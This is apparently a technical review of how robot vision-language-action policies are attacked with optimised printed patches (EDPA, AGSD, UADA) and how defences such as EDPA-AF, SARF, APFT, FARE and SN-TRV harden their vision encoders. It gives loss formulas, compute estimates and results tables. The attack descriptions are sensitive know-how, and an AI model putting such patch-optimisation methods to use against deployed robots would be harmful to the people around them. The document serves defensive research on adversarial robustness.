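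A policy can also appear robust because it ignores an input. OpenVLA-OFT performed well with reworded instructions, but it did almost as well on the Object suite with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different item in the same scene, its success rate fell nearly to zero, and the robot usually went for the original item.

Combined changes reduce success more than their separate results suggest. If one change preserves 90% of normal success and another preserves 80%, both together would preserve 72% if their effects were independent. In 2,000 trials per condition, OpenVLA-OFT consistently succeeded less often under pairs of changes than this calculation would predict. A developer who varies one condition at a time should therefore also test combinations.

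Other policies have since passed the total of 79.5%. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) lists published totals of 83.9% for VLANeXt and 85.7% for π0.5. VLANeXt's developers chose its design by comparing LIBERO-Plus scores, so its total is weaker evidence of how it handles variation outside the benchmark.

Training on randomly varied scenes need not reduce success in unaltered ones. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA policy on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. When trained only on demonstrations from unaltered scenes, the policy succeeded in 50.3% of attempts in those scenes. Adding demonstrations from randomised scenes raised this to 78.5%, and adding five times as many raised it to 88.2%. The added demonstrations also gave the policy more examples of the tasks, so the gain cannot be attributed to randomisation alone. The amount of data alone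 does not explain the gain either, because success fell from 50.3% to 30.2% when Ye and colleagues first trained the network on 232,600 recordings from a general collection of robot data and then on the demonstrations from unaltered scenes.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the LIBERO-Plus policy against optimised patches. The pixel calculation suggests that its training offers little protection, because the training data contain no pattern chosen to mislead the network. π0.5, which has a high total score on LIBERO-Plus, did resist the patch of Pang and colleagues, but that attack did not use π0.5's weights.

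### Directing the search without going to the extreme

A developer can take a middle course between uniform sampling and a full worst-case search by sampling difficult conditions more often. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) first tested this idea by hand in *Active Domain Randomization*, using a simulated moon lander whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20. Lower strengths made landing harder, and landing was impossible below 7.5. Training only on strengths from 8 to 11 gave better results across the whole range than training uniformly on all of it.

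The designer usually does not know in advance which conditions are hard, so Mehta and colleagues automated the choice:

1. A sampling program proposes several sets of conditions within the designer's ranges.
2. The current policy runs under each set and also in a reference environment with standard settings.
3. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell from the robot's behaviour which environment it was in.
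4. The sampling program receives a higher reward for conditions under which the behaviour is easier to tell apart from the reference.
5. The policy trains on the proposed conditions, and the cycle repeats.

On the lander, the program sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy had mastered them, and then moved to weak ones. The policy performed nearly as well as the one trained with the hand-picked range. The program outperformed uniform sampling both on the lander and on a simulated arm with eight varied conditions.

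However, a policy can behave differently without performing worse. With a weaker engine, for example, a good policy should use more thrust. The measure makes more sense for changes of colour or lighting, which should leave the robot's movements much the same. Guo and colleagues apply a related idea to VLA policies, using a bandit algorithm to choose the kind of perturbation.

An adversary free to choose any condition has the opposite problem, because it may pick one that no policy can handle. Lanier and colleagues give the example of a robot that must fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which one holds it. One cabinet is easy to reach, one is harder and one is locked. Suppose success earns 2 points from the easy cabinet and 1 from the harder one, a failed attempt loses 1 point, and not trying earns 0. An unrestricted adversary always puts the bowl in the locked cabinet,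 so the robot learns not to try.

Their method, FARR, calls a condition feasible if some policy could earn a reward of at least λ under it, and heavily penalizes the adversary for choosing an infeasible one. With λ = 1, the adversary's best choice becomes the harder cabinet, and the robot learns to fetch the bowl. In a grid world and three simulated control tasks, FARR gave better worst-case results over the feasible conditions than domain randomization or an unrestricted adversary. Its drawback is the extra computation needed to estimate how well the best policy could do under a condition, which determines whether that condition is feasible.

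This problem hardly arises with small pixel changes, because the bowl is still visible and the demonstrated action is still right. But a large patch can hide the bowl completely, and training on such images teaches the policy to guess.

Training against a single adversary can also produce a policy that withstands only a narrow range of disturbances. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or turns. The paper's method trains several adversaries and picks one at random for each episode. The table gives average rewards for three simulated walking robots, tested with combinations of friction that were not used in training.

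| Robot | Ordinary training | Domain randomization | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against several adversaries clearly helped on Hopper and somewhat on Half-Cheetah, but made little difference on Ant. Vinitsky and colleagues also tested each policy against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary did much worse against these unfamiliar ones, while policies trained against three lost little performance. Part of the difference could be that the three adversaries were weaker, since each got only a share of the training.

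Domain randomization did best on two of the three robots, though it had an advantage because the extreme values used in the tests came from its training ranges. Poorly chosen ranges can make it worse than ordinary training, as happened on Half-Cheetah. There, the policy had become good at low friction at the expense of everything else, and using a different range of friction values fixed the problem.

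### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on who sets the conditions and how many numbers describe them. Random variation is the better starting point for lighting, camera placement and blur, where nobody is trying to make the robot fail. The developer should then measure success under each condition, not just the average, and sample the conditions where the robot fails more often in further training.

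If an attacker can set thousands of pixel values, training should use worst-case search, because random draws will almost never include the harmful patterns. The search should exclude changes that make the task impossible. It should also be rerun as the policy's weights change, because a policy trained against one stored patch can learn a fixed correction that works only for that patch.

A printed patch calls for both methods: a search for the pattern and, as in expectation over transformation, an average over random changes T in how the camera sees it. With x_{T(δ)} for the image that contains the changed patch, the objective is

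min over θ of max over δ of E over x and T of L(θ, x_{T(δ)}, y)

The maximum is taken outside the average because the attacker has to print the patch before knowing the scene or the camera angle. If the order were reversed, the policy would train against an attacker who can print a new patch for every frame, which is a harder problem than the one it will face.

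## Fine-tuning only the vision encoder against patches

A printed patch affects a VLA policy through its vision encoder. If the encoder produced the same features with the patch as without it, the language model and action head would receive the same input and output the same movement. A developer can therefore try fine-tuning only the encoder. This changes the encoder's weights but not the network's structure, so it adds no delay to a control step. It does not protect against reworded instructions, which do not pass through the encoder.

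The encoder is also a small part of the policy. According to *ROCKET* (2026), OpenVLA's encoder has 600 million parameters and its language model has 7 billion, so the encoder holds about 8% of the total.

### How much this saves

Training with the Adam optimiser stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it changes. At four bytes per number, these take 7.2 GB of extra memory for the encoder and 91 GB for the whole policy, which is too much for an 80 GB graphics card. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder on an NVIDIA A100. Training small added matrices instead of the full weights would also save memory, but it would still require nearly all the same passes through the network.

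The unit of computation here is one forward pass of one image through the encoder. The computation in a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of vectors they process. The encoder processes 256 image regions, and the language model processes about 280 vectors (the image regions, the instruction and the action) with many more weights. A forward pass therefore takes about 13 units through the language model and about 14 through the whole policy.

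An attack step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels. This takes 2 units of compute if the attacker's loss depends only on the encoder's features, and 28 if it depends on the action. A weight update also needs the gradient with respect to the weights, so it takes three times as much compute as a forward pass. Training the whole policy on a clean and a patched version of each image therefore takes 84 units (2 images × 3 × 14 units per forward pass). Training only the encoder on both takes 6, plus 1 for a frozen copy that supplies the target.

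| Attack steps per update | Whole policy | Encoder only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (patches prepared beforehand) | 84 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 | 112 | 9 | 12 |
| 7 | 280 | 21 | 13 |

Training for 50,000 updates on 16 images each, with one attack step, would take about six hours for the encoder and just over three days for the whole policy on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second. These rough estimates assume that the attack and defence losses use nothing computed after the encoder's output. If either loss does, its gradient must pass back through the language model, even if that model's weights are frozen.

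### EDPA-AF: matching the features of the clean image

Xu and colleagues published a defence together with their EDPA attack, and later papers call it EDPA-AF, for adversarial fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the encoder. One, E₀, stays frozen as a reference, and the other, E, will be trained.
2. Start with a patch of random pixel values.
3. Draw a batch of recorded images with their instructions, paste in the patch, and move each of its pixel values by 2/255 in the direction that raises the EDPA loss.
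4. Update E on the clean and the patched images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 50,000 updates, replacing the patch with a new random one every 1,000.

The loss in step 4 is

α‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − α)‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖², with α = 0.5

where v is the clean image and v′ the same image with the patch. The first term keeps the features of clean images where they were. The second pulls the features of patched images towards the ones the original encoder gave without a patch. Suppose one feature is 1.0 on the clean image and 1.6 with the patch. The loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. If training moves the two values to 1.05 and 1.2, the loss falls to about 0.02, at the price of a small shift on the clean image.

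Both terms use the frozen encoder's outputs as their target. If the fine-tuned encoder only had to match its own clean and patched outputs, it could do so perfectly by giving the same features for every image, which would make it useless to the robot.

The language model and the action head stay frozen, and the loss uses no demonstrated actions. Xu and colleagues count the projector as part of the encoder, so the loss compares features in the form the language model receives.

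The patch, which all the images share, therefore changes along with the encoder throughout training. To reduce computation, Pang and colleagues suggest instead storing a bank of patches for each public base model. Developers could reuse the bank to train every policy built on that model. Pang and colleagues did not test this as a defence.

EDPA-AF's search is also limited. It optimizes each patch for at most 1,000 steps between resets, while Xu and colleagues optimize their attack patches for up to 50,000. A patch still has time to form, since a pixel value needs about 128 steps to cross its full range. The search raises a different loss from the one that training lowers, so the procedure only approximates the min–max formula.

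In the authors' tests on LIBERO, EDPA-AF raised OpenVLA's average success under EDPA from zero to 34.2%. Success varied widely by suite, with 60.6% on Spatial, 41.4% on Object, 26.1% on Goal and 8.8% on Long. Task difficulty explains only part of this variation, because the attacked policy kept about three quarters of its clean success on Spatial but about a sixth on Long. Small remaining errors probably have more time to accumulate in longer tasks.

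Success with a random patch rose from 53.3% to 72.9%, almost as high as with no patch. This may be because the training patch is close to noise for a while after each reset. Average clean success fell by about 1.5 points.

Recorded images come without object locations, so the training patch sometimes covers an object the robot needs. Xu and colleagues warn that training on such examples may harm the encoder.

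Xu and colleagues tested the defence only on OpenVLA. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, applied it to two policies with two cameras. With patches on both cameras, OpenVLA-OFT's success rose from 22.2% to 96.2% on Goal and from 10.0% to 85.2% on Long. π0's success under EDPA rose from 49.6% to 89.4% on Goal and from 32.8% to 72.6% on Long. On a real PiPER arm, a small tabletop robot, the undefended π0 completed 68.0% of attempts with no patch and 20.3% with a printed EDPA patch in view. After EDPA-AF, it completed 48.5% with the patch in view. The OpenVLA-OFT patches were optimised against the undefended policy, and newly optimised ones did more damage.

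### SARF: correcting where the policy attends

Matching all features equally can leave large action errors, because some features affect the action far more than others. Suppose the movement is 10a + 0.1b, where a and b are features, and a patch shifts a by 0.1 and b by 1. The squared feature error is 1.01, and the movement is off by 1.1. An encoder that removes the shift in b but not in a cuts the squared feature error by 99%, but the movement is still off by 1.0.

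Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, therefore study attention, the weights that set how much each image region contributes when the network computes a token. They argue that a patch works by drawing the action tokens' attention away from the gripper and the target object. Their attack, Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), searches for a patch that directly diverts this attention and also disturbs the image features and their match with the instruction. It cut OpenVLA's success rate to zero on all four suites.

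Their defence, SARF, uses a teacher and a student that start from the same policy. The frozen teacher receives the clean image and the student receives the patched one. Only the student's vision encoder changes, to minimise

0.5 × L_feat + 1.0 × L_attn + 0.3 × L_geo

The first part, feature anchoring, compares the student's feature vector sᵢ with the teacher's vector tᵢ for each of the N image regions:

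L_feat = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ cos(sᵢ, tᵢ)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. EDPA-AF's squared distance also penalises a difference in length.

The attention loss covers every attention head h (the network computes several sets of attention weights in parallel) and every action token q:

L_attn = average over h and q of JS(P_teacher, P_student)

P is the share of attention that the token gives to each image region. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the midpoint of the two. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the teacher splits its attention equally between bowl and gripper, while the attacked student gives each 10% and the patch 80%. The divergence is then 0.42, and it falls to 0.04 if training brings the student to 45%, 45% and 10%.

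The third loss preserves the relations between regions that matter for the task:

L_geo = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ (Gˢᵢⱼ − Gᵗᵢⱼ)² / (Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ + ε)

Gᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the features of regions i and j, for the student (s) or the teacher (t), and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight Mᵢⱼ is (mᵢmⱼ)², where mᵢ is the most attention that any word of the instruction gives to region i in the teacher. If mᵢ and mⱼ are both 0.8, the weight is 0.41. If one of them is 0.1 instead, the weight is 0.0064, so background regions have little effect.

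The attention weights come from the frozen language model, so training has to change the encoder's features until that model attends to the right places. Training through the language model removes most of SARF's saving in computation, but not its saving in memory. With one attack step through the whole policy, a SARF update takes about 71 units of computation on the earlier scale, compared with 9 for EDPA-AF and about 70 for adversarial training of the whole policy on patched images alone.

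### Results and ablations

The table gives OpenVLA's average success (%) over the four LIBERO suites, calculated from the failure rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Attack | Undefended | EDPA-AF | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 73.3 | 76.6 |
| Random patch | 50.5 | 72.9 | 75.4 |
| UADA | 2.7 | 21.7 | 73.2 |
| UPA | 2.7 | 38.6 | 74.0 |
| EDPA | 0.0 | 34.2 | 72.6 |
| AGSD | 0.0 | 3.5 | 71.4 |

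Under AGSD, SARF reduced the average failure rate from 100% to 28.6%, even though the authors optimised a new patch against the defended policy. The failure rate ranged from 14.2% on Object to 56.8% on Long, where the undefended policy fails 46.2% of the time without an attack.

On the real PiPER arm, each task had 100 trials per condition, with varied object positions, camera angles and distances. The columns under "patch" show success (%) with the same printed AGSD patch.

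| Task | Undefended, no patch | Undefended, patch | EDPA-AF, patch | SARF, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79 | 32 | 51 | 74 |
| Open drawer | 71 | 23 | 42 | 63 |
| Stack | 66 | 14 | 29 | 58 |
| Average | 72.0 | 23.0 | 40.7 | 65.0 |

SARF's rise from 23.0% to 65.0% is far larger than chance would produce in 300 trials. Zhang and colleagues do not report SARF's success rate on the real arm without a patch, so it is unclear whether the defence lowers success in that setting.

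They also removed parts of the loss and measured success (%) on the Spatial suite:

| Losses used | No patch | Random patch | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 85.6 | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| Without geometry | 86.0 | 78.5 | 64.2 |
| Without feature anchoring | 68.4 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| Without attention | 85.8 | 55.4 | 12.5 |
| Attention only | 65.3 | 58.9 | 45.6 |
| Geometry only | 62.1 | 40.2 | 18.4 |

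The attention loss accounts for most of the robustness to AGSD. Without it, success was 12.5%, close to EDPA-AF's 9.8% on the same suite, which fits the argument that similar features are not enough for robustness. But the attention loss alone reached only 45.6% and lowered clean success by about 20 points. The policy needs the feature anchor to perform well on ordinary tasks. The geometric loss adds 18.8 points under attack while barely lowering clean success. The ablation covers one suite and one attack, so the best balance of the three losses could differ elsewhere.

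### How far to trust the comparison

The same team built the AGSD attack and the SARF defence. AGSD pulls the action tokens' attention onto the patch, and SARF does nearly the opposite by putting it back. A good result against AGSD therefore partly reflects that SARF was designed for that problem. The results against UADA, UPA and EDPA are more informative in this respect because other teams designed those attacks. Zhang and colleagues list adaptive attacks by third parties as future work.

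The size of SARF's advantage over EDPA-AF is also uncertain. Apart from the AGSD row, the EDPA-AF averages in the first table are the same as those Xu and colleagues had published, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues copied them instead of rerunning the defence. The team later compared matched versions of both defences in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, where EDPA-AF did much better under EDPA, scoring 60.4% on Goal instead of 26.1%, and 27.6% on Long instead of 8.8%. SARF's results were the same as before, so its lead shrank from 48.5 to 14.2 points on Goal and from 37.2 to 18.4 on Long. EDPA-AF still gave almost no protection against AGSD.

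Yin and Zhang, who also co-wrote the SARF paper, give yet other figures for EDPA-AF. On Object, their failure rate under EDPA is 99.8%, against 58.6% in the SARF paper. This looks like a copying error, because their Object figures for UADA, UPA and EDPA each equal the SARF paper's figure for the next attack in the list. On Long, two of their EDPA-AF figures equal SARF's own. Their table is therefore poor evidence about EDPA-AF.

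Their own defence, APFT, extends SARF to windows of four consecutive images. It adds a loss for the change in attention from one image to the next, because they observed that an attacked policy tends to stay fixed on the patch:

L_time = average over steps of ‖w × (ΔPˢ − ΔPᵗ)‖²

ΔP is the student's or teacher's change in attention since the previous image, and w gives more weight to regions that matter for the task. Under VASA, a version of AGSD that also favours smooth, printable patterns, OpenVLA's average failure rate was 25.9% with APFT. In 2,000 trials on the PiPER arm across five tasks and four conditions, average success under attack rose from 23.0% to 67.4%.

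The extra loss probably does not account for the 2.7-point improvement over SARF in simulation. The attacks were not identical, and the smoothness requirement restricts the attacker. If OpenVLA's attention is right at every step, the changes between steps are right too, so the new loss mainly puts more weight on a target that SARF already has.

### Two ways the defence can fail

Fine-tuning only the vision encoder may shift its features away from what the frozen language model can use. OpenVLA's language model learned to use one particular encoder's features and cannot adapt when only that encoder changes. The clearest sign of this drift is a higher failure rate on clean inputs. In the ablation without feature anchoring, clean failure on Spatial rose from 14.4% to 31.6%.

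Average feature similarity may not reveal this. An average cosine of 0.99 over 256 regions could mean that every region changed slightly, or that two or three regions now have features with no similarity to the originals while the rest are unchanged. If those regions show a drawer handle, the robot may miss it. A developer should check the regions that matter for the task separately, and run whole tasks without a patch.

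The encoder may also resist only the kind of patch it trained on. EDPA-AF gained 34 points against EDPA but only 19 against UADA, which can exploit any remaining feature differences that affect the robot's movement. EDPA-AF nearly restores clean success with random patches, so a high score there is little evidence of resistance to attacks like UADA. A more useful test includes at least one attack whose objective was not used in training, preferably one that uses gradients from the whole policy.

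### Changing the projector instead

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also change the visual pathway, but they leave the encoder alone and replace the projector that connects it to the language model. They found that noisy images substantially degraded the features at this stage. Their method doesn't use adversarial training or corrupted training images.

The new projector adds two outputs:

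Z = MLP(X) + tanh(λ) × IB(X)

X is the set of image features, MLP is an ordinary small network that preserves fine spatial detail, and λ is a learned number that controls how much the second branch contributes. That branch, IB (for "information bottleneck"), measures how strongly each pair of feature channels varies together across the image and passes the result through a sigmoid to get a gate between 0 and 1. The idea is that channels carrying random noise correlate weakly with those that describe objects, so the gates suppress them. In the published formula, however, a correlation of zero gives a gate of 0.5, so the noise would pass at half strength.

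Fu and colleagues built the module into VLA-Adapter, a policy with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, and retrained it on LIBERO. They tested it with up to 19 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur and fog. At the highest severity, average success over the four suites rose from 40.3% to 67.4%, while clean success stayed near 96%. Removing the ordinary branch lowered average success on corrupted images from 79.1% to 76.0%. Replacing the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes channels compete for a fixed total, lowered it to 62.8%. They adjusted one training setting to suit the type of task, which may have raised the scores slightly.

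They also tested their policy on a real two-armed robot with oil or a plastic cover on the camera lens. Its success rate fell less than VLA-Adapter's in nearly every comparison, but each condition had only ten trials, so a single trial changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

None of these corruptions was chosen by searching for the worst input. An optimised patch could produce features that correlate strongly with those of real objects, and the gates would then let them through. StableVLA is therefore a promising defence against a dirty lens or a poor camera, but its results are not evidence that it protects against adversarial patches.

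## Reusing a hardened vision encoder on other tasks

EDPA-AF and SARF each harden the encoder of one particular policy. A developer with ten policies for ten tasks would have to repeat the training for each one. Two proposed methods would avoid this repetition. A developer can harden a general-purpose encoder on ordinary photographs before building any policy on it, or harden the encoders of one or two finished policies and add the resulting change in weights to the encoders of the other policies.

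### Hardening on ordinary photographs

Many vision-language models use the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that gives an image and its caption similar feature vectors. CLIP can also classify an image by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and picking the phrase with the highest cosine similarity.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, applies adversarial training to this classifier. For each photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of images labelled by class, PGD searches for the small pixel change that most raises the classification loss. Training then updates the encoder to classify the altered photograph correctly.

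Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. It involves only the names of ImageNet's classes, so it does nothing to preserve the features of other things. It also ignores the length of the feature vector. If fine-tuning turns the vector (3, 4) into (6, 8), all the cosines and the loss stay the same, but a language model that uses the vector directly receives numbers twice as large as those it was trained on.

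Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor a text encoder. It minimises

average over x of [ max over z within the budget of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

where x is a photograph, z an altered version of it, φ the encoder in training and φ₀ a frozen copy of the original. In the example above, the change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a loss of at least 25. The unaltered photograph is itself within the budget, so a small worst-case loss also guarantees that clean features have hardly moved. EDPA-AF's loss on patched images has the same form, but it needs a separate term for clean images because its search never includes an image without a patch.

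Schlarmann and colleagues trained their vision encoder for two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per update. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced the squared distance with the cosine similarity between the encoder's own outputs for the clean and the altered photograph. They argue that a vector's direction captures the meaning of an image better than its length does. But cosine similarity ignores length, so the problem with length returns, and the loss does not tie the encoder to its original features.

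An encoder that collapsed to giving every image the same vector would also achieve a perfect Sim-CLIP loss. To prevent this, Hossain and Imteaj compute the loss twice, treating each of the two outputs as a constant in turn, and average the results. In their published formula, however, this exactly halves the gradient of the plain cosine loss without changing its direction. The encoder more likely avoided collapse because training was short and started from a good encoder.

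### Results inside vision-language models

Schlarmann and colleagues put the hardened encoders into LLaVA-1.5, an open model that describes images and answers questions about them, without retraining the rest of the model. The table gives the average score over two captioning and two question-answering tasks. Budgets are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Vision encoder | No attack | Attack with budget 2 | Attack with budget 4 |
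|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, training budget 4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, training budget 2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, training budget 4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE did better than TeCoA at the same training budget, both with and without an attack. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) calls FARE's loss of clean performance minimal, which is reasonable for the smaller budget but understates the loss at the larger one, where the average falls by 11 points. At both budgets, FARE's performance under attack remains far below normal.

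The hardened encoders did better against targeted attacks, which try to make LLaVA output one exact sentence. The attack succeeded on all 150 combinations of image and sentence with the original CLIP encoder, but it never succeeded at attack budgets of 2 or 4 with FARE at the larger training budget. The attack ran for 10,000 steps because it succeeded much less often with 500, which would have made the defences look better than they were.

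Hardening an encoder on ImageNet can also damage its features for images unlike those in ImageNet. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the encoder as a classifier on 13 other datasets, FARE at the larger budget lowered average clean accuracy from 73.1% to 61.1%. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. Images from a robot's wrist camera also look unlike most ImageNet photographs, but the EuroSAT result can't be used to estimate the size of the loss on them.

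Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP beats FARE on most tasks. Malik, Naseer and Khan found otherwise in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), after retraining both encoders at a higher image resolution and using a stronger attack. This attack tries several reference answers, then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. The next table gives LLaVA's scores without an attack and under this attack with a budget of 8.

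| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

Sim-CLIP was slightly worse than FARE on average, but better on two of the four question-answering sets. Differences in attack strength probably explain much of the disagreement. On one captioning set with an attack budget of 4, Hossain and Imteaj measured a score of 83.5 for FARE, while Schlarmann and colleagues measured 40.9.

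The best encoder of similar size, AdvXLCLIP-L, was adversarially trained on images and captions from across the web. It does not reproduce CLIP's features, so LLaVA has to be trained to use it. Malik and colleagues conclude that staying close to CLIP's features limits how robust an encoder can become. Their comparison does not isolate this effect, because AdvXLCLIP-L was also adversarially trained on far more data.

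Adversarial training of LLaVA's projector and language model raised the attacked caption score from 41.6 to 43.5 with AdvXLCLIP-L. With the original CLIP encoder, it left the attacked score at zero and cut the clean score from 100.3 to 54.8. Updating the robust encoder along with the projector and language model lowered the attacked score from 43.5 to 35.1, so later training can undo part of an encoder's robustness even when that training is adversarial.

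### No test found in a VLA policy

A search found no tests of a hardened encoder inside a VLA policy. The results from vision-language models are weak evidence about robot policies, partly because they come from attacks that change every pixel slightly, whereas a printed patch completely changes a few pixels.

A hardened version of a public encoder also would not fit OpenVLA. OpenVLA's encoders were trained further on robot data, so its language model is adapted to features that differ from those of the public encoders. The developer would have to either build the policy on the hardened encoder from the start, and risk losing robustness during robot training, or run FARE on the policy's own encoder afterwards, which is close to what EDPA-AF does.

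OpenVLA has two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so TeCoA cannot harden it, but FARE can. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used FARE to make robust versions of DINOv2 and its predecessor, DINO. They measured how often each encoder matched human judgments of which of two images looks more like a third. The original DINO scored 90.2% on clean images and 1.1% under attack, while the hardened DINO scored 90.9% and 72.2%. They report that hardening DINOv2 also improved its clean score. Judging overall similarity is much less demanding than locating a drawer handle, so these results do not show that a robot could still be controlled well with a hardened encoder.

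Hardening only one encoder of a pair probably isn't enough. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested models that combine DINOv2 with either CLIP or SigLIP. They altered only the image given to DINOv2 and left the other encoder's image clean. With a budget of 8, the caption score fell from 113.8 to 6.0 for the pair with CLIP, and from 125.9 to 25.2 for the pair with SigLIP. OpenVLA also combines DINOv2 with SigLIP, so it could still be vulnerable to attacks on DINOv2 even if SigLIP were perfectly robust.

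The closest test in robot control concerns world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after a given action, which a planner can use to choose what the robot does. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, hardened the encoders of four world models with FARE and attacked them with small pixel changes. On two simple simulated tasks, the hardened encoders restored planning success almost completely for two of the models.

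Hardening protected Cosmos 3, a large world model, less than it protected the two simpler models. Rathbun and colleagues tested Cosmos 3 on recordings of real robots, attacking it by pushing the features of one scene towards those of another. They measured how far the features moved from their clean values, as a fraction of the squared distance between the two scenes. Hardening reduced this fraction from 0.81 to 0.36 in Cosmos 3, and to 0.01 or less in the simpler models.

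Rathbun and colleagues' results support hardening the encoder first. If an attack makes the encoder produce the same features for two different scenes, no later part of the network can tell them apart. When they trained only the predicting network on attacked images, robustness hardly improved and performance on clean images fell.

They also found it important to train on images from the task itself instead of ImageNet. Their explanation is that the encoder has to discard the attacker's changes but keep the details the task depends on. For a robot, these may include a one-centimetre difference in the gripper's position, which training on ImageNet does little to preserve. If the same holds for VLA policies, hardening the encoder once on general photographs will not be enough.

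### Adding one policy's defence to another

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang and colleagues reuse a defence learned on robot images. They first harden the encoder of a source policy with EDPA-AF or SARF. The defence update is the resulting change in its weights:

Δ = hardened weights − original weights

They then add Δ to the encoder of another policy, the target. For example, if hardening moved one weight in the source from 0.50 to 0.53 and the same weight in the target is 0.47, the target's weight becomes 0.50. Adding Δ needs no gradients, no attack on the target and no images from its task, and the target policy runs as fast as before.

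With several sources, the obvious choice is to average their updates, but averaging shortens them when they point in different directions. Take two updates of length 10, (10, 0) and (0, 10). Their mean is (5, 5), with a length of only 7.1. SN-TRV, short for Source-Norm Transferable Robustness Vector, keeps the direction of the mean but restores the average length of the sources:

Δ_SN = (average length of the updates ÷ length of their mean) × mean update

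In the example, this gives (7.1, 7.1), which again has a length of 10.

Zhang and colleagues took one update from LIBERO's Spatial suite and one from Object. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.094 (an angle of about 85°), which is weak but far above the 0.00004 or so typical of two random changes to 600 million weights. The two updates had an average length of 10.60 and their mean had a length of 7.84, so the scale factor is 10.60 ÷ 7.84 = 1.352.

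These figures are consistent with two updates of almost equal length. If so, the plain mean moves the encoder 55% as far in each source's direction as that source's own update did, and SN-TRV moves it 74% as far. Adding the two updates together (doubling the mean) moves it 109% as far, but the total change is 48% longer than either source update.

### Results on LIBERO

The hardened encoder was reused in OpenVLA-OFT policies for the Goal and Long suites, which were not used to update it. The table gives success rates (%) with no attack and with EDPA patches on both camera images. These patches are fixed, and patches newly optimised against the SN-TRV policies reduce success rates further.

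| Change to the encoder | Goal, clean | Goal, attacked | Long, clean | Long, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 |
| Spatial update | 93.0 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Object update | 92.8 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 60.6 |
| Mean of the two | 94.6 | 76.6 | 90.4 | 62.0 |
| SN-TRV (1.352 × mean) | 97.2 | 95.4 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| 2 × mean | 86.4 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 54.4 |
| EDPA-AF on the target suite | 96.4 | 96.2 | 92.6 | 85.2 |

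Most of the gain comes from reuse. The Spatial update alone raises success under attack on Goal by 65 points, and SN-TRV adds another 8. The plain mean does worse than the Spatial update on both suites, which suggests that shortening the update weakens the defence.

The exact scale factor matters less. Under attack, a factor of 1.25 gave 91.8% on Goal and 74.6% on Long, and a factor of √2 (1.414) gave 93.6% and 76.2%. Each figure comes from 500 attempts, so SN-TRV's lead over √2 could be due to chance. Two equally long updates would give a factor of √2 if they were at right angles and 1 if they were identical, so the rule leaves a narrow range of factors in this setting. That range does exclude adding the updates together, which lowered clean success by 11 points on Goal and 16 on Long.

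The defence depends on more than the length of the update. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the half of the encoder's parameter groups in which the two updates agreed best, and scaling the result to the same length of 10.60. Success under attack was 89.4% on Goal and 70.6% on Long, lower than with SN-TRV on both suites. The parameter groups in which the updates agree less therefore seem to contribute to the defence.

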